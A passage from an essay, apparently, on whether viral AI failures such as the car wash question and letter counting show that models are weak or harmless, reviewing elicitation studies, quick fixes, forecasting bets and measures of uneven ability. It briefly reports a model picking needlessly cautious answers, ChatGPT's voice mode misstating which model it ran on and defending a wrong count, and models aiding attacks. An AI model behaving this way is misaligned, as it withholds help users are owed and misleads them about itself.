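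To find out whether people would do better, Opper had the data company Rapidata ask 10,000 people the same question with the same two options, and 71.5% chose to drive. Wunderlich concludes that GPT-5 is about as reliable as the average person, but the human figure is the share of people who answered correctly, while the GPT-5 figure is how often a single model did. A person who has understood the question will probably give the same answer ten times in a row.

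Some respondents surely clicked without reading. Wunderlich describes them as having two buttons and no time to think, and mentions no reward for a right answer. But if the careless ones clicked at random and everyone else was right, 57% of all respondents must have been careless. It seems more likely that a fair number read the question and still said to walk.

The test has other limits. Opper has an interest in the result, since its article recommends the company's own "context engineering" features against such failures. The forced choice also differs from ordinary use, where a chatbot can mention both options or ask where the car is, and a model that picks at random would be right half the time.

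### How distance decides the answer

Li and colleagues tried to find out what the wrong answers depend on. They tested seven models that anyone can download: four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3, the newer Qwen3.5-27B, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B. The number in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters. The researchers added "Final:" after the question and measured the probability each model assigned to "WALK" and "DRIVE" as the next word. The models wrote nothing, so they had no chance to reason before answering.

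Their score is the logarithm of the probability of "WALK" minus the logarithm of the probability of "DRIVE". At zero the two answers are equally likely, and a positive score means "WALK" is more likely. At +2.2, "WALK" is about nine times as likely as "DRIVE", and at −2.4, "DRIVE" is about eleven times as likely as "WALK". The researchers worded the question in six ways with the car wash 100 metres away, and six of the seven models gave "WALK" the higher probability every time.

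They then varied the distance in 14 steps from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. As a control, they asked the same models about going to a coffee shop, where it makes sense to walk short distances and drive long ones. If a model treated the presence of the car as a requirement, its car wash score would be negative at every distance. None of the models showed this pattern. The models' preference for walking to the car wash fell with distance along nearly the same S-shaped curve as their preference for walking to get coffee, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.97. The need to wash the car shifted the whole curve towards driving by a roughly constant amount.

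| Model | Average score at 100 m | Favours driving to the car wash from | Favours driving to the coffee shop from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +13.8 | 1 km | 10 km |
| Qwen3-8B | +4.7 | 200 m | 1 km |
| Qwen3-14B | +12.0 | 500 m | 3 km |
| Qwen3-32B | +5.9 | 2 km | 5 km |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +2.2 | 1 km | 3 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +2.3 | 3 km | never, up to 100 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | −2.4 | 10 m | 500 m |

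The models thus treat washing the car as one reason to drive, and a short distance can outweigh it. GPT-OSS-20B, answering without any reasoning, chose walking even for a coffee 100 kilometres away, which also shows how crude such answers can be.

A second experiment supports this. When the researchers blanked out the distance, made it vaguer or changed it to 100 kilometres, every model moved towards driving. Similar changes to the purpose of the trip had smaller effects, and not always in the expected direction. The size of the difference depended heavily on the replacement text, so the researchers rely mainly on the curves.

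GPT-OSS-120B, the exception, favoured driving in all six wordings. Its curve has the same shape as the others but starts lower, because it hardly prefers walking even when the coffee is 10 metres away. A small push towards driving is therefore enough to change its answer, and it gets the car wash question right without treating the car as decisive. It was not consistently right, as it chose to drive in only one of ten runs in Wunderlich's test, where it had to fill in its reasoning.

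Li and colleagues also asked 14 models 500 everyday questions with hidden requirements, ten times each. Questions in which some object has to be at the destination, as with the car wash, were the hardest kind for 12 of the 14 models, which averaged 61.5% on them and between 82% and 93% on the other kinds. GPT-OSS-120B answered them correctly only 31.7% of the time.

A correct answer can also be misleading. In July 2026 the researchers gave ten models 100 pairs of scenarios that differ by a word or two, so that the hidden requirement applies in only one of them. For instance, the user has to move a couch in one version and a lamp in the other. Each model answered each version seven times. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the cautious option every time it was necessary, but also 18% of the time when it wasn't, compared with 10% for human raters. A model may therefore pass the car wash test because it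 generally favors the cautious answer. This makes the test weaker evidence than it seems about models that pass as well as those that fail.

### What the instructions change

Two studies by Jo tested whether better instructions help. In February 2026, Jo asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the car wash question 20 times under each of six sets of instructions, with the car wash 100 metres away.

- With no instructions, the model never said to drive. Telling it to act as an expert adviser made its answers longer and no better.
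- Telling it who the user was and that the car was parked in the driveway produced 6 right answers.
- Telling it to organise its answer under the headings Situation, Task, Action and Result, a format that people use to prepare for job interviews, produced 17.
- The headings and the user's details together produced 19, and adding some background about why the car was dirty brought the total to 20.

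The headings contain no information about cars. Jo attributes their effect to the Task heading, which makes the model write down what the user wants to achieve before it recommends anything. The stated task was about the car, such as getting it to the car wash, in all 17 right answers and about the person in the three wrong ones. Once the model has written that the car must get to the car wash, it continues from that sentence, much as it counts letters better after spelling out the word.

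After each wrong answer, Jo also asked how the car would get washed if the user was walking. The model corrected 19 of the 20 wrong answers it had given without instructions. As Jo acknowledges, the question practically gives the answer away. A neutral "Are you sure?" would have been a better test.

The headings did not work everywhere. In March 2026, Jo repeated the test with the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 (*Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, 2026). With the same short instructions, it was right 20 times out of 20 and then 100 out of 100. Jo also runs InterviewMate, a program that coaches people during job interviews, and added the headings to its instructions, which had grown to more than 60 lines. With those instructions, Sonnet 4.6 was right 0 times out of 20 with one user profile and 6 out of 20 with another.

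Jo blames instructions such as "Lead with specifics" for pushing the model to answer first and reason afterwards. One response began "Short answer: Walk." and then correctly worked out that the car had to be there. The explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it by removing those instructions one at a time. It also didn't include the bare question, so we can't tell how much of the perfect score came from the headings and how much from the newer model.

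In both studies, Jo counted "drive" as the only right answer and never asked about a coffee shop, so instructions that made the model recommend driving everywhere would have scored just as well. To check for this, Li and colleagues tested three general instructions on four models, such as listing the conditions that must hold for the goal to succeed. Only one of the twelve combinations reliably improved a model's ability to tell when a hidden requirement applied, and the gain was small. They didn't test Jo's headings, although their instruction to break the goal into steps is similar.

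### Knowing the fact and not using it

A model might say "walk" because it doesn't know that a car has to be at the car wash to be washed, or because it knows this but doesn't apply it. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (July 2026) tried to tell these apart with 1,145 requests, each describing a plan that can't work and including numbers that invite a calculation. A user might plan to carry water with a slotted spoon, for example, or to fill up an electric car at a petrol station. The model passes if it points out the problem and doesn't go along with the plan. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest pass rate of the 12 models, at 54.8%, and eight models were below 30%. The more numbers a request contained, the worse the models did.

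These percentages don't show how often models make such mistakes in everyday use, because the researchers selected for failure. They tried each request on a strong model while building the set and rewrote those it handled correctly.

More importantly, the researchers took all the answers in which Claude 4.6, GLM-5.1, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-R1 had identified that the plan couldn't work but helped with it anyway, and asked the models about the underlying fact without the misleading request. The models corrected over 90% of their wrong answers. The researchers conclude that the failure is one of "elicitation, not competence".

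This conclusion is too strong for the whole benchmark. The researchers re-asked only the cases in which the model had already shown that it saw the problem, so it could be expected to know the fact. Those cases were 13.2% of all requests for Claude Opus 4.6. In another 41.1%, it carried out the impossible plan without any sign of noticing, and the researchers didn't check what it knew there. But when they added a sentence or two telling the model to check first whether the task was feasible, pass rates across the whole benchmark rose for both models they tested this on. So a good part of the remaining failures must also have come from the model not using knowledge it had.

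### Competence, performance and elicitation

Linguists since Noam Chomsky have distinguished competence, what a speaker knows of a language, from performance, what the speaker actually says when tired, hurried or distracted. The distinction is also useful for language models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0 out of 20 on the bare question, but its competence must have been higher, since adding four headings unrelated to cars raised its score to 17.

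People also get these questions wrong when they know the relevant facts. Li and colleagues paid trained raters 35 dollars an hour to judge questions with hidden requirements, and the raters chose the right action in 96% of their ratings when the requirement applied. That figure is somewhat inflated because the researchers kept only the questions on which the raters agreed. But Rapidata's respondents, who chose between two buttons and had little reason to care, answered the car wash question correctly 71.5% of the time. That doesn't mean more than a quarter of people don't know where cars get washed.

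Elicitation aims to close the gap between a model's performance and its competence. Testers can rarely be sure they have closed it, so a failed test gives only a lower bound on what the model can do. The less effort the testers made, the further the model's true ability may be above that bound. A typical viral failure is a single attempt, in a default setting, at a question people share because it makes models fail, so the lower bound it gives is almost useless.

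Successes can also mislead. The question has only two possible answers, so a model that says "drive" once in ten runs has not shown that it can solve the puzzle. Sonar's essay on calories shows that a model can reach the right answer through nonsensical reasoning. A large, repeatable change such as Jo's, together with reasoning that mentions the car, is better evidence. Luck matters much less when a task has no short list of possible answers, so a model that writes a working program once in ten attempts has shown that it can write that program.

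### The upside-down cup

Giving the model more information helped less with another puzzle from the same period. Phil Nguyen, who makes comic videos of this kind on Instagram, told chatbots that a friend had given him a cup with a sealed top and an open bottom, and asked how to drink from it. The answer is to turn the cup over. According to the IBM article, the chatbots said that drinking from the cup was impossible, and ChatGPT called it a novelty item. After Nguyen showed it a photo, ChatGPT still said the cup was unusable. When he turned the cup the right way up on camera, it said the cup must be reversible.

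The car wash question leaves a requirement unstated, while the cup question describes an ordinary object as if it were defective, and the model answers as if the description were correct. Marina Danilevsky, another IBM scientist, says ChatGPT kept to its wrong answer because language models don't learn from a correction until their developers train them again. That explains why the next user would get the same wrong answer, but not why the model made no use of a photo in the same conversation, since text added later in a conversation normally does influence its answers.

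The article doesn't specify which model or mode Nguyen used, and nobody seems to have repeated the test under controlled conditions. Danilevsky says models no longer fail either puzzle because they have learned both from Reddit. However, Kimi K2.6 still recommended walking in Opper's *I want to wash my car*, a later poll of three models.

### Should a competent system need coaxing?

Many people would find this too generous to the model. If a new employee walked to the car wash and left the car at home, his manager would not be reassured to hear that he does better when asked to write down the purpose of each trip. Competence includes noticing which facts matter without being told. On this view, a model that knows a car has to be at the car wash, but uses that fact only when prompted, lacks the more important ability.

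The studies offer some support for this. Jo and the salience researchers wrote their instructions knowing about the trap, and a user suspicious enough to ask for a feasibility check hardly needs the answer. Most users never change the settings. InterviewMate's instructions included the helpful headings, but it still gave the wrong answer because it also had to follow dozens of other instructions. Wunderlich considers the models that are sometimes right the most dangerous for businesses, since they can pass a test and then fail in use.

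This is a good argument about whether to rely on a chatbot. If a hospital or a bank uses a model in its default setting, its patients or customers get the default performance, however well the model can do in a laboratory. But the argument from trivial failure is meant to support a different claim, that the model can't do serious damage. Someone who wants to use AI for an attack will choose the strongest model available, switch on reasoning, reword the request and try again after each failure, so the results will be much closer to the model's best performance than to its default.

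The objection is stronger for an AI system that works on its own. A long plan has many unwritten requirements, and the system has to notice them itself if no person is there to point them out. A model that overlooks the need to bring the car to the car wash might make the same kind of mistake during a cyberattack. This is probably the best argument from the car wash question for doubting that AI is dangerous.

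How reassuring such a failure is depends on what happens after the mistake. A user who gets bad advice in a chat may stop there, while a system carrying out a plan often gets a sign that a step has failed, such as an error message. Claude Sonnet 4.5 corrected 19 of its 20 wrong answers after a single pointed question, but ChatGPT saw the cup the right way up and explained the evidence away.

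## Quick fixes and the claim that the method itself is limited

On 28 April 2026 OpenAI announced on ChatGPT's official X account that "at long last" the chatbot could count the r's in "strawberry". The post also claimed that it could now solve the car wash question, which chatbots get wrong by overlooking that the car has to make the trip. Users soon replied with "cranberry", which has three r's, and one of them, Nathan Espinoza, posted a screenshot in which ChatGPT counted only one. According to TechRadar's *ChatGPT just announced it can finally pass the simple ‘how many “r”s* (2026), the site's AI editor then tried OpenAI's newest model, GPT-5.5, which counted three r's in "strawberry" but two in "cranberry" and advised him to walk to the car wash.

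Some viral failures disappear within weeks. Optimists think engineers quickly repaired a shallow fault, while sceptics think the company taught its chatbot one answer and left the weakness in place. Either can be right, depending on what the company changed, which companies seldom disclose.

### Four kinds of fix

The easiest fix is to train a model on the answer to the specific question. Once a question is famous, it appears with its answer all over the web, and later models train on those pages. A company can also add the question and answer to the training material on purpose. The IBM scientist Marina Danilevsky said that models had learned the car wash puzzle from Reddit. She also said that each correction competes with millions of other pieces of text in training, so learning from Reddit could take a while or fail. Grok told the TechRadar editor that the car had to come along and added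 that the question had become a popular test for people and AIs, which suggests that it had encountered the question before.

A company can also add an instruction to the system prompt, a text placed before every conversation that users usually don't see. *Claude's System Prompt*, a blog post from May 2025, lists several lines that its author calls "hot fixes". One told Claude to assign a number to each letter before giving a count. Another, which O'Reilly's *Unpacking Claude's System Prompt* prints in full, told it to quote every condition of a classic puzzle word for word, in case the puzzle was a new variant.

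The prompts for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 in Anthropic's *System Prompts* no longer contain the counting line, presumably because the company thought newer models didn't need it. But screenshots from November 2025 show Claude 4.5 making mistakes on altered versions of "strawberry".

Another option is to leave the fast model as it is and pass the question to something better, such as a short program or a reasoning mode. This works only if the software passes it on. In the "Seventeen" video of September 2026, ChatGPT's voice mode insisted that the word has three e's and claimed to run on GPT-6. An OpenAI employee told Husk that it actually ran on an older model, GPT-Live-1, which can delegate to stronger models but hadn't done so. Landymore (2026) reports in *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted* that Husk then asked why a user's objections didn't trigger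 the handover, and that the employee called this a "good point". GPT-Live-1 had already miscounted the same word in July, so two months of publicity had not been enough to fix the problem.

The most valuable fixes improve a model's general ability, as happened with arithmetic. GPT-3 received numbers in irregular chunks. "2020" was one token, but "2021" was two, "20" and "21", so the model had to memorise 2020 + 1 = 2021 as a fact about unrelated symbols. According to *LLMs Can't See Pixels or Characters*, developers have since changed how they split numbers, and models became good at maths once they could see the digits. Other things improved in the same years, including reasoning modes, so the new tokenizers probably account for only part of the improvement. The gain extends to sums that nobody has ever posted online, which stored answers could not cover.

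### Testing a fix with held-out variants

One can tell these fixes apart by asking a held-out variant. This is a question that needs the same ability as the famous one but has not circulated, so the company couldn't have prepared for it and a model can't have learned its answer. "Cranberry" worked more or less like this on 28 April 2026, though it will be less useful now.

| What the company changed | Famous question | Held-out variant | What removes the gain |
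|---|---|---|---|
| Stored answer | Right | Wrong about as often as before | Changing the word |
| Instruction | Right | Right if the instruction covers it | Using the model without the company's system prompt |
| Tool or reasoning mode | Right if the software uses it | Right if the software uses it | Switching the tool or reasoning off |
| General ability | Right | Right | None of the above |

Outsiders can run most of these checks. For example, Anthropic's published prompts apply to its website and apps but not to the interface programmers use, so anyone can ask the same model the same question with and without them.

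Real cases are less clear-cut than the table. One wrong answer to a variant may be bad luck, or the variant may be harder than the original. There is also a range between a stored answer and a general ability, because a company can train a model on one word, the names of every fruit, or thousands of letter-counting exercises. A good test therefore uses many variants, including some quite different from the original, and repeats each one.

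It also helps to check the reasons a model gives. Of the six answers in which Claude Sonnet 4.6, running inside Jo's interview-coaching program, recommended driving to the car wash, only two mentioned that the car had to be there. The other four were correct but left out that reason, so they are little evidence that the model understood the problem.

### "Blueberry" and "cranberry"

Users had already tried "blueberry" in place of "strawberry" at the launch of GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Keegan (2025) reports in *GPT-5* that Altman had called the model "a legitimate PhD level expert in anything". That evening the sociologist Kieran Healy (2025), in *Blueberry Hill*, posted a conversation in which GPT-5 counted three b's in "blueberry" and defended the count through several rounds of objections. One of his students asked the same question and got the right answer. Another user asked for a list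 of the US states with an r in their names, and GPT-5 included Indiana, Illinois and Texas.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) describes the model as a "unified system" that decides when to answer quickly and when to think longer. The day after launch, in a statement quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, Altman said this switch had been broken for part of launch day, which made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". The broken switch can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5's quick chat version still made mistakes the following week, when a tester repeatedly put both berry questions to ten models through the API. It got "strawberry" right in all 100 attempts but often miscounted "blueberry". Most of the other models got both right every time. They had come out before "blueberry" went viral, so they can't have learned the answer from the publicity. The test therefore showed that GPT-5's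 quick version had a narrow fix for "strawberry", while most of the other models had a broader ability to count letters.

Healy was unimpressed by people who offered him better prompts. He objected that companies can't benefit from the hype and then blame every failure on users who believed it. This is a fair complaint about marketing, but it applies equally to harmless and dangerous products.

The "cranberry" episode is harder to interpret. TechRadar and 24tv.ua's *ChatGPT наконец-то может ответить на вопрос, который был ему не под силу* (2026) suspected that OpenAI had hard-coded the answers to the famous questions. The "strawberry" result fits that suspicion, but the evidence comes from two people, who got different wrong counts. A hard-coded answer to the car wash question should have worked for TechRadar's editor, who asked about the usual 50 metres and still got the advice to walk.

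OpenAI didn't name a model, so it may also have meant a different one from the one the editor tried. Goldman (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.5*, reports that the company released GPT-5.5 to paying subscribers on 23 April, when ChatGPT had over 900 million weekly users and over 50 million subscribers. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the faster GPT-5.5 Instant began replacing GPT-5.3 for everyone on 5 May. So most people who saw the announcement were probably using GPT-5.3, and the claim could have been true of that model but not of the editor's.

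Claude Sonnet 4.6 also advised the editor to walk, while Gemini and Grok caught the problem. Danilevsky's claim that models had learned the puzzle was therefore too broad, at least for late April. It was still too broad in July, when a sample reply in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* called the question "trickier than it sounds" and then recommended walking. Letter-counting errors also persisted. On 3 June, five weeks after "at long last", Yank-Jacobs (2026), in *Why AI can solve hard math problems but can't count*, asked ChatGPT how many n's there are in the days of the week, and it answered incorrectly.

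### The claim that the method cannot generalise

The viral examples of letter-counting failures moved from "strawberry" to "blueberry", then to "cranberry" and "seventeen". Some sceptics conclude that a system trained to predict text picks up answers without learning the rule behind them. In *Scott Alexander’s Misleading Victory Lap*, a post from the summer of 2025, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that generative AI can memorise anything and that companies can produce extra training data for any known problem. He says this produces a "Band-Aid" that works for one problem and not for the next. He attributes the failures to "limitations inherent in LLMs" (large language models), which more engineering of the same kind would not remove.

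Marcus also borrows the psychologist John R. Anderson's point that many different mechanisms can produce the same answer. A correct reply to a public question is therefore weak evidence of how the model arrived at it. A wrong reply is weak evidence too, since "two r's" may come from tokenization, from having to answer at once or from a broken switch, and only some of these are faults of the method.

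Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on deep learning, goes further and dismisses the danger. In 2024, as Meta's chief AI scientist, he told the Wall Street Journal that the idea that humans should fear AI was "complete B.S.", and he called AI dumber than a cat. PC Gamer's *Will AI grow so powerful it can threaten us?* repeats the remarks and notes that Meta had a stake in the question.

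### How earlier predictions turned out

A claim about what the method can never do is hard to test, but some sceptics have made dated predictions about particular tasks. The best-documented case concerns image generators, which in June 2022 could put the right objects into a scene but mixed up how they related, for example putting a fox's lipstick on an astronaut. In *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, the blogger Scott Alexander recalls that he expected the problem to go away within months. A commenter called Vitor replied that this was the central problem and probably "AI-complete", meaning as hard as building a fully intelligent machine.

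Alexander and his opponent bet 100 dollars on five prompts, one of which described an oil painting of a man in a factory looking at a cat in a top hat. The best model available on 1 June 2025 would get ten attempts at each prompt. Alexander would win if, for three of the five prompts, at least one image was right in every detail.

| Date | Model | Prompts right | Judged by |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 (OpenAI) | 0 of 5 | Alexander |
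| September 2022 | Imagen (Google) | 1 of 5 | Surge AI, a data-labelling company |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 (OpenAI) | 2 of 5 | Surge AI |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 (Google) | 3 of 5 | Alexander |
| June 2025 | ChatGPT 4o (OpenAI) | 5 of 5 | Alexander; the agreed referee, Gwern, confirmed the win |

Vitor was wrong, but the progress Alexander expected within a few months took three years. Alexander claimed victory in September 2022, in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, but withdrew the claim after Surge's staff accepted only one of the three images he was counting on.

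Marcus accepts that Alexander won the bet but denies that the model has mastered combining parts into wholes. He asked the same model for five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person, a five-legged dog and a bear with three heads, and it failed four times in a row. Alexander reports that the model also failed when he asked for a fox wearing lipstick, with a red basketball under its arm, a newspaper with a given headline, and a raven on its shoulder with a key in its beak. Most of those elements come from the original five prompts, and the model could draw them separately but not all correctly in one picture.

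The five prompts had also been public for three years, so a model could have trained on them. Edwin Chen was already asking how well they measured image understanding when he ran Surge's second round of judging, in *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet*. But Marcus himself reports that ChatGPT 4o correctly drew a held-out variant, a scientist in a nightclub holding a blue frisbee with a red basketball on top, and he calls the model markedly better than DALL-E 2. The improvement seems to have extended to new scenes about as complicated as the original five, but not to harder ones.

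Nobody seems to have systematically re-run one of Marcus's lists of failures on later models, though it would be useful. The closest attempt is in the comments on a post he wrote in early 2025. One reader tried his queries on other models and reported that a version of OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Experimental Advanced got them right, while Gemini 1.5 returned no answer. Another used GPT-4o and got a table with several states missing. A third objected that answers posted from other models had also contained mistakes. All these models were available at the same time, so the comments are further evidence that results depend heavily on the choice of model, but they reveal very little about progress.

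Arithmetic is a better example for the optimists. According to Alexander, Marcus in 2020 took GPT-2's failure to add 2 and 1 as a sign that it was time to consider "investing in different approaches". By June 2026, Yank-Jacobs took it for granted that models solve historic maths problems, and was puzzled only that they still can't count letters.

Each of François Chollet's ARC puzzles shows small coloured grids, and the solver has to infer the rule that connects them. In an interview summarised in *On the Dwarkesh Chollet Podcast*, Chollet doubted that language models alone would solve the puzzles, though he called it an empirical question. In July 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported in *Claude Opus 5* that this model had scored 97.5% on the first version. The best score on the third version was about half a percent when it came out in March 2026. By September GPT-6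 Astra had reached 62.7% in the foundation's standard set-up, according to its post *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

A sceptic can reply that the systems behind these scores do more than predict text, since they are also trained to solve problems step by step and they write out long chains of reasoning. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander's blog, who appears to be Marcus, says his main claim in 2022 was about pure scaling of training data. That is a reasonable defence, but it limits the claim to a method that leading companies no longer rely on alone. People who worry about AI are concerned with the systems companies actually build, including their reasoning and tools.

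Neither side's examples are a random sample, since Alexander writes about failures that went away and Marcus about failures that stayed. Still, forecasts that a particular task would need a whole new approach have done badly, even if the fix sometimes took years longer than optimists expected. The forecast that some silly failure will always be easy to find has done well, and Husk found one with a single word in September 2026. Marcus predicts that counterexamples "evident even to a teenager" will still be easy to find at the end of 2027.

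### Whether limited generality would limit danger

If Marcus is right that language models never get far beyond what they have trained on, that would be good evidence against some scenarios, above all one in which an AI outwits humanity in a situation nobody has met before. It would be much weaker evidence against harms that consist of familiar steps. If companies can train away any known weakness by producing enough examples, they can also train in any skill for which examples exist, and there are many published examples of how to break into software. A person directing the model can supply the judgement it lacks in new situations.

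LeCun's comparison of AI to a cat is an odd one to use in an argument about safety. A cat copes with an unfamiliar room better than a chatbot would, but people don't worry about cats bringing down a power grid. If cats beat AI at the kind of intelligence LeCun has in mind, that kind of intelligence can't be what makes a system dangerous. PC Gamer's writer adds that an AI doesn't need to be smarter than a housecat to replace human artists.

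Difficulty in combining familiar parts would be a more relevant limit. A long cyberattack depends on many steps that have to fit together, and a model that can handle each step separately might fail at the whole, as ChatGPT 4o did with its fox. But an attacker can often check each step before starting the next, unlike someone who wants one perfect picture. Measuring how much protection this limit offers would require tests on long tasks that resemble attacks, because counting the r's in "strawberry" involves almost no combining.

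## Uneven abilities and whether easy failures predict hard ones

The premise that whoever fails an easy task will also fail harder ones is a good rule of thumb for people, because human abilities tend to go together and people learn skills in a certain order. A program trained on text need not share either trait.

### Why the premise works for people

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, reviews the research that followed. Scores on different tests correlate positively in nearly every population psychologists have studied, and a single statistical factor, known as g, typically accounts for 40 to 60% of the variation. It also predicts school results and job performance. Psychologists still disagree about whether g is a real capacity of the brain or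 only reflects overlap in the skills the tests require, but either way, a person who fails one test is more likely to do badly on others.

Children learn to count before they add, and to add before they do algebra, partly because schools teach in that order and partly because algebra uses addition. An adult who can't add therefore almost certainly hasn't learned algebra.

Even so, people's abilities only roughly fit the single scale of difficulty that the premise assumes. Some good engineers spell badly, for example, and a factor that accounts for half of the variation in ability leaves the other half unexplained.

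Models seem to fit the picture less well. In *AwarenessBench* (September 2026), the best model beat all three groups of human participants on 9 of 13 mental functions. Models were markedly weaker at self-awareness and metacognition (judging one's own thinking) than at social or situational awareness, and this gap was larger than in people. The paper also reports an average score range of 45.27 points for models and 9.44 for the human groups. Part of that difference may come from comparing strong models with weak ones, and averaging over a group of people hides how uneven each person is.

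### Moravec's observation

In *Mind Children* (1988), the Carnegie Mellon roboticist Hans Moravec described a similar mismatch. He wrote that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old.

He gave more examples in *The Universal Robot* (1991). His university had built two computers that ranked among the world's top 100 chess players, but somebody had to type in the moves. A robot that could find and move ordinary chess pieces would have been complex and unreliable. He also wrote that a medical program might prescribe an antibiotic for a broken bicycle, because it had no model of people, diseases or bicycles.

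Moravec's explanation is evolutionary. Our ancestors spent hundreds of millions of years seeing and moving, but perhaps less than a hundred thousand reasoning abstractly. People therefore find seeing effortless and chess hard, although seeing takes far more computation. On this account, how hard a task feels depends partly on our evolutionary history, which tells us little about how hard the task is for a machine.

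The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues in AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* that nobody has ever tested the paradox. AI researchers pay attention to tasks that are easy for people and hard for machines, such as playing football, and to the reverse, such as searching the web. They ignore the many tasks that are easy for both, such as tic-tac-toe, and those that seem hard for both, such as predicting share prices. Leaving those out makes human and machine difficulty look like opposites. He also points out that computer vision was a standard example of something hard for machines until a breakthrough around 2012.

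His objection is a good reason not to use human difficulty to forecast AI in either direction. Inferring that science will soon be easy for computers because chess was is the same kind of mistake as inferring that a chatbot can't hack because it can't spell. Moravec's examples are still counterexamples to the ordering premise, which fails as a general rule whether human and machine difficulty are inversely related or only loosely related.

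Two recent comparisons found a loose relation between what people find hard and what models find hard. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) used the New York Times word game Spelling Bee, with data from 10,000 solvers per puzzle, to compare how difficult words were for people with how often models missed them. The rank correlation, a measure of how closely two rankings agree, was 0.28 to 0.30 for four Qwen models of different sizes, and the highest figure was 0.42, for Claude Haiku. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), which concerns the automatic marking of short written answers, found that the questions human markers disagreed about were not reliably the ones models marked badly, though disagreement between markers is only a rough measure of difficulty.

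### The jagged frontier

Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and his co-authors described this unevenness as a "jagged technological frontier" in a working paper of September 2023. AI does tasks inside the frontier well, but other tasks that look about as hard to a person lie outside it. *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026), from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, looks back at the 2023 paper's experiment. The researchers randomly assigned 758 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts.

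In one assignment, developing and marketing a new product, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more subtasks, worked about 25% faster and produced work that human graders rated about 32% higher. The other was a brand strategy case in which consultants had to reconcile a spreadsheet with clues in interview notes. Without AI, 84.5% got it right, compared with 70.6% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those who had also received an introduction to using it. GPT-4 handled the numbers correctly but missed the clue in the interviews, and many consultants accepted its wrong answer.

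This is only indirect evidence against the ordering premise. The experiment measured consultants using a chatbot rather than the chatbot alone, and it used a 2023 model on two kinds of assignment. The assignment GPT-4 got wrong was difficult, so a defender of the premise could say that GPT-4 failed the harder task. The experiment does show that experienced professionals, doing work much like their own, couldn't tell where the model would fail.

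### Measuring the unevenness

Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose a way to put a number on it. They work at Google DeepMind, and this Altman is Dan Altman, not OpenAI's chief executive. Their method compares a model with people on each task and then asks how much the result varies from task to task. The model's score on task *i* is

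$$z_i = \max\left(-C,\ \min\left(C,\ \frac{x_i-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}\right)\right)$$

where $x_i$ is the model's raw result, $\mu_i$ is the human average and $\sigma_i$ is the human standard deviation, which measures how widely people's results spread around the average. The fraction gives the model's distance from the average person in standard deviations. The limit $C$, which might be 3, stops one extreme result from dominating the rest. The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of the model's own scores across $N$ tasks:

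$$J = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(z_i-\bar z\right)^2}$$

Here $\bar z$ is the model's average score. An index of 0 means that the model is equally far above or below people at everything, so a very strong model and a very weak one can both have an index of 0.

Morris and colleagues work through an example with two of Google's models. The tasks are AIME 2025, a 15-question mathematics contest, and ARC-AGI-1, the first version of the grid puzzles mentioned in the previous section.

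| Model and task | Human average | Human standard deviation | Model's result | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, mathematics | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 | +1.99 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, visual puzzles | 64.2% | 22.8% | 41% | −1.02 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, mathematics | 6.24 | 3.5 | 14.25 | +2.29 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, visual puzzles | 64.2% | 22.8% | 75% | +0.47 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro's score in mathematics is (13.20 − 6.24) / 3.5 = 1.99. With only two tasks, the index is half the distance between the two scores, which is 1.50 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.91 for Gemini 3 Pro. The newer model was therefore more even, and it was also better on average, scoring 1.38 compared with 0.49.

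The example shows how badly the ordering premise can fail. Gemini 2.5 Pro's result on the puzzles would put a person in roughly the bottom sixth of adults, and anyone judging the model by that result alone would have badly underestimated its mathematical ability.

Morris and colleagues make clear that the two tasks only illustrate the method. The numbers depend heavily on the choice of tasks and of people to compare with. They compared the models with experts on the mathematics and with average adults on the puzzles. If they had used average adults for both, the gap would probably have been larger. Part of the fall in the index comes from the contest's 15-point limit, since even a perfect result would score only +2.50. The puzzle weakness has since disappeared in the strongest models. Claude Opus 5's 97.5% in July 2026 would score about +1.46 if the test sets are comparable.

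On trivial tasks, the index can give the same score to a model that occasionally fails and one that always fails. Suppose people count letters correctly 99% of the time, with a standard deviation of two percentage points. A model that is right 90% of the time would be 4.5 standard deviations below average, and if scores are limited to 3 standard deviations from the average, it would score −3. A model that never got the count right would also score −3.

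### Whether unevenness makes a model safer

Morris and colleagues argue that unevenness can be dangerous or reassuring, depending on which abilities are strong and which are weak. A model with superhuman ability in coding or science but little awareness of context could create what they call a "Golem Problem", after the clay servant of Jewish legend that followed orders literally. Such a model might pursue a narrow goal without anticipating the consequences, or someone might misuse it.

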